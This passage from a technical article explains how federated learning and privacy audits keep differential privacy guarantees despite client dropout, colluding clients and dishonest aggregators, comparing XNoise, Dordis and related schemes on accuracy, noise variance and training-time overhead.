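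The earlier scheme, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, also seems to have a privacy problem that they do not mention. The aggregator sees the total with the old noise and can compute the total with the new noise. If the two noises are independent, it can average the totals and reduce the noise below the target. In the audit of 100 phones, if none dropped out, the old noise would have a variance of 167 and the new noise 100. The best weighted average would have a variance of only 62.5, about what would remain if 40 phones' noise were lost. XNoise avoids this problem because the noise that remains was in the total from the start.

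A survivor may still leave before revealing its seeds, so each client splits the seeds of its removable parts into Shamir shares and sends them to the other clients before anyone uploads data. If Chloe's phone disconnects during the removal, the aggregator requests Ana's and Ben's shares of her seed in one more round of messages. If too few clients respond, her excess noise stays in the total, which makes the result less accurate but no less private.

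### Accuracy, dishonest servers and colluders

XNoise kept ε at 6 in all three tasks, at every dropout rate up to 40%. Ordinary distributed noise exceeded the privacy budget. XNoise's accuracy was at most 0.9 percentage points lower, at 65.7% compared with 66.6% on CIFAR-10 at 20% dropout. At 40% dropout, it was 0.4 points more accurate despite adding more noise. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a little noise can prevent overfitting, but they published no measure of spread, so differences this small may well be chance.

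The Reddit test is weak evidence about accuracy, because the model had learned so little that more noise could not make it much worse. Its perplexity was above 2,100 in every run, so it was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2,100 equally likely words.

The guarantee holds only while dropout stays within the planned tolerance. If more clients drop out, even noise portions sized for the worst case add up to too little. The operator can choose a secure aggregation threshold that stops the clients from unmasking a total with too little noise.

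A malicious aggregator could understate how many clients had dropped out, so that the survivors revealed too many seeds. With 100 phones and a tolerance of 40 dropouts, an aggregator that lost 40 phones but reported losing none would leave a variance of 60, the same as with no correction for dropout. Dordis therefore has each client sign the current round. The aggregator must show the survivors a valid signature from every client it counts as present, and it cannot forge one for a phone that has left. Jiang and colleagues prove that this works, but their experiments covered only semi-honest parties.

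Colluding clients cause a similar loss, because they can subtract their own noise from the total. Capano and colleagues handle both problems with one rule, which gives each client a variance of

σ² / (n − colluders − dropouts).

With 100 phones, 40 possible dropouts and 10 possible colluders, each phone adds noise with a variance of 100/50 = 2. According to the review, most of the federated systems it covers make no allowance for collusion. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) includes similar extra noise, but has three servers draw it. Each server adds half the required variance, so enough remains if one subtracts its own noise.

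Large noise reserves reduce a trained model's accuracy. Capano and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 100 clients per round at ε = 1. Its accuracy was 87.1% with just the required noise, 80.0% with a reserve for 50 colluders, and 15.2% with a reserve for 99. A reserve for 50 dropouts would add the same noise as one for 50 colluders, so it should reduce accuracy by about as much if every client stayed and the aggregator removed none of the extra noise.

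### Where the training time goes

Adding noise takes a client very little time, but secure aggregation takes most of a training round. Jiang and colleagues report that it took 86% to 91% of training time in their tests with 32 to 64 clients and 10% dropout, though their chart shows higher shares, from 91% without noise to 97% with it. With 64 clients and noise, one round took 1.28 hours.

The share of a round spent on aggregation depends on the model and the equipment. In Capano and colleagues' test of a small model on a fast local network, aggregation took up to 95% of a round without noise and 75% with it. The share fell because differential privacy also requires each client to limit the influence of its records, which slows local training. Drawing the noise on the clients took 0.005 seconds, or 2% of the round, while having servers draw it jointly took 2.9 seconds and made a round about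 12 times as long.

Without any speed-up, XNoise lengthened a round by up to 34% when no clients dropped out and by up to 12% when 30% did, when there was less noise to remove.

Dordis uses pipelining to recover the time. In an ordinary round, the server's processors are idle for up to 53% of the time, the clients' for up to 63%, and the network for up to 93%. Dordis cuts each model update into chunks so that all three can work at once. While the server unmasks the first chunk, the network can carry the second and the clients can mask the third. The system measures how long each step takes and chooses the number of chunks accordingly.

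Pipelining made training up to 2.4 times as fast. For a model with 20 million parameters at 20% dropout, it cut a round with XNoise and the 2017 secure aggregation protocol from 41 minutes to 17. A model with one million parameters hardly benefited, and in one test the time fell from 6.0 to 5.8 minutes. Pipelining would not help an audit that runs separately from training, because eight counts are far too few to be worth splitting into chunks.

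### One audit instead of hundreds of rounds

Training spreads its privacy budget over many rounds, so an operator who notices missing noise can add more in later rounds or stop. In a single audit, the aggregator has already seen the total by the time anyone could correct the noise. The operator can still count the surviving clients, and should report the actual ε, 0.63 in the example above, rather than the planned 0.48.

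On the other hand, planning for the worst does much less harm in an audit. If the operator of the 100-phone audit prepares for 40 dropouts and nobody leaves, the standard deviation is 12.9 instead of 10. The estimate is somewhat less precise, but an audit has no later rounds in which the extra error could spoil a model. With many thousands of phones, the difference would be negligible for all but the smallest groups.

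The operator can use the secure aggregation threshold to decide how much noise each client should add. With 1,000 clients, of whom 100 may collude with a malicious aggregator, the 2017 protocol never reveals a total that includes fewer than 451 honest clients. If each client adds 1/451 of the required variance, every total that the aggregator can unmask contains enough honest noise. If all 1,000 clients stay and nobody colludes, the standard deviation is 49% larger than necessary. If the required standard deviation is 10, for example, the actual one is about 15, an error of 5% for a group of 300 people.

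XNoise would remove this excess, but its backup shares grow with the square of the number of clients. Jiang and colleagues' traffic figures (0.6 MB per client for 100 clients and 5.5 MB for 300) imply about 60 MB per client for 1,000. The keys and shares for the rest of the audit total 224 KB per client.

An audit could do without the backup, because eight counts need only eight noise values, which take up no more space than a seed. Each surviving phone could add up its excess parts and send the result directly, in about 32 bytes. If ten of the 100 phones dropped out before uploading and five more left during the removal, the excess noise of those five would stay in the total and raise its standard deviation from 10 to 10.1. The surviving phones would still have to check the signatures before answering, and answer only once, because a second answer for a different number of dropouts could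 expose noise that has to stay secret.
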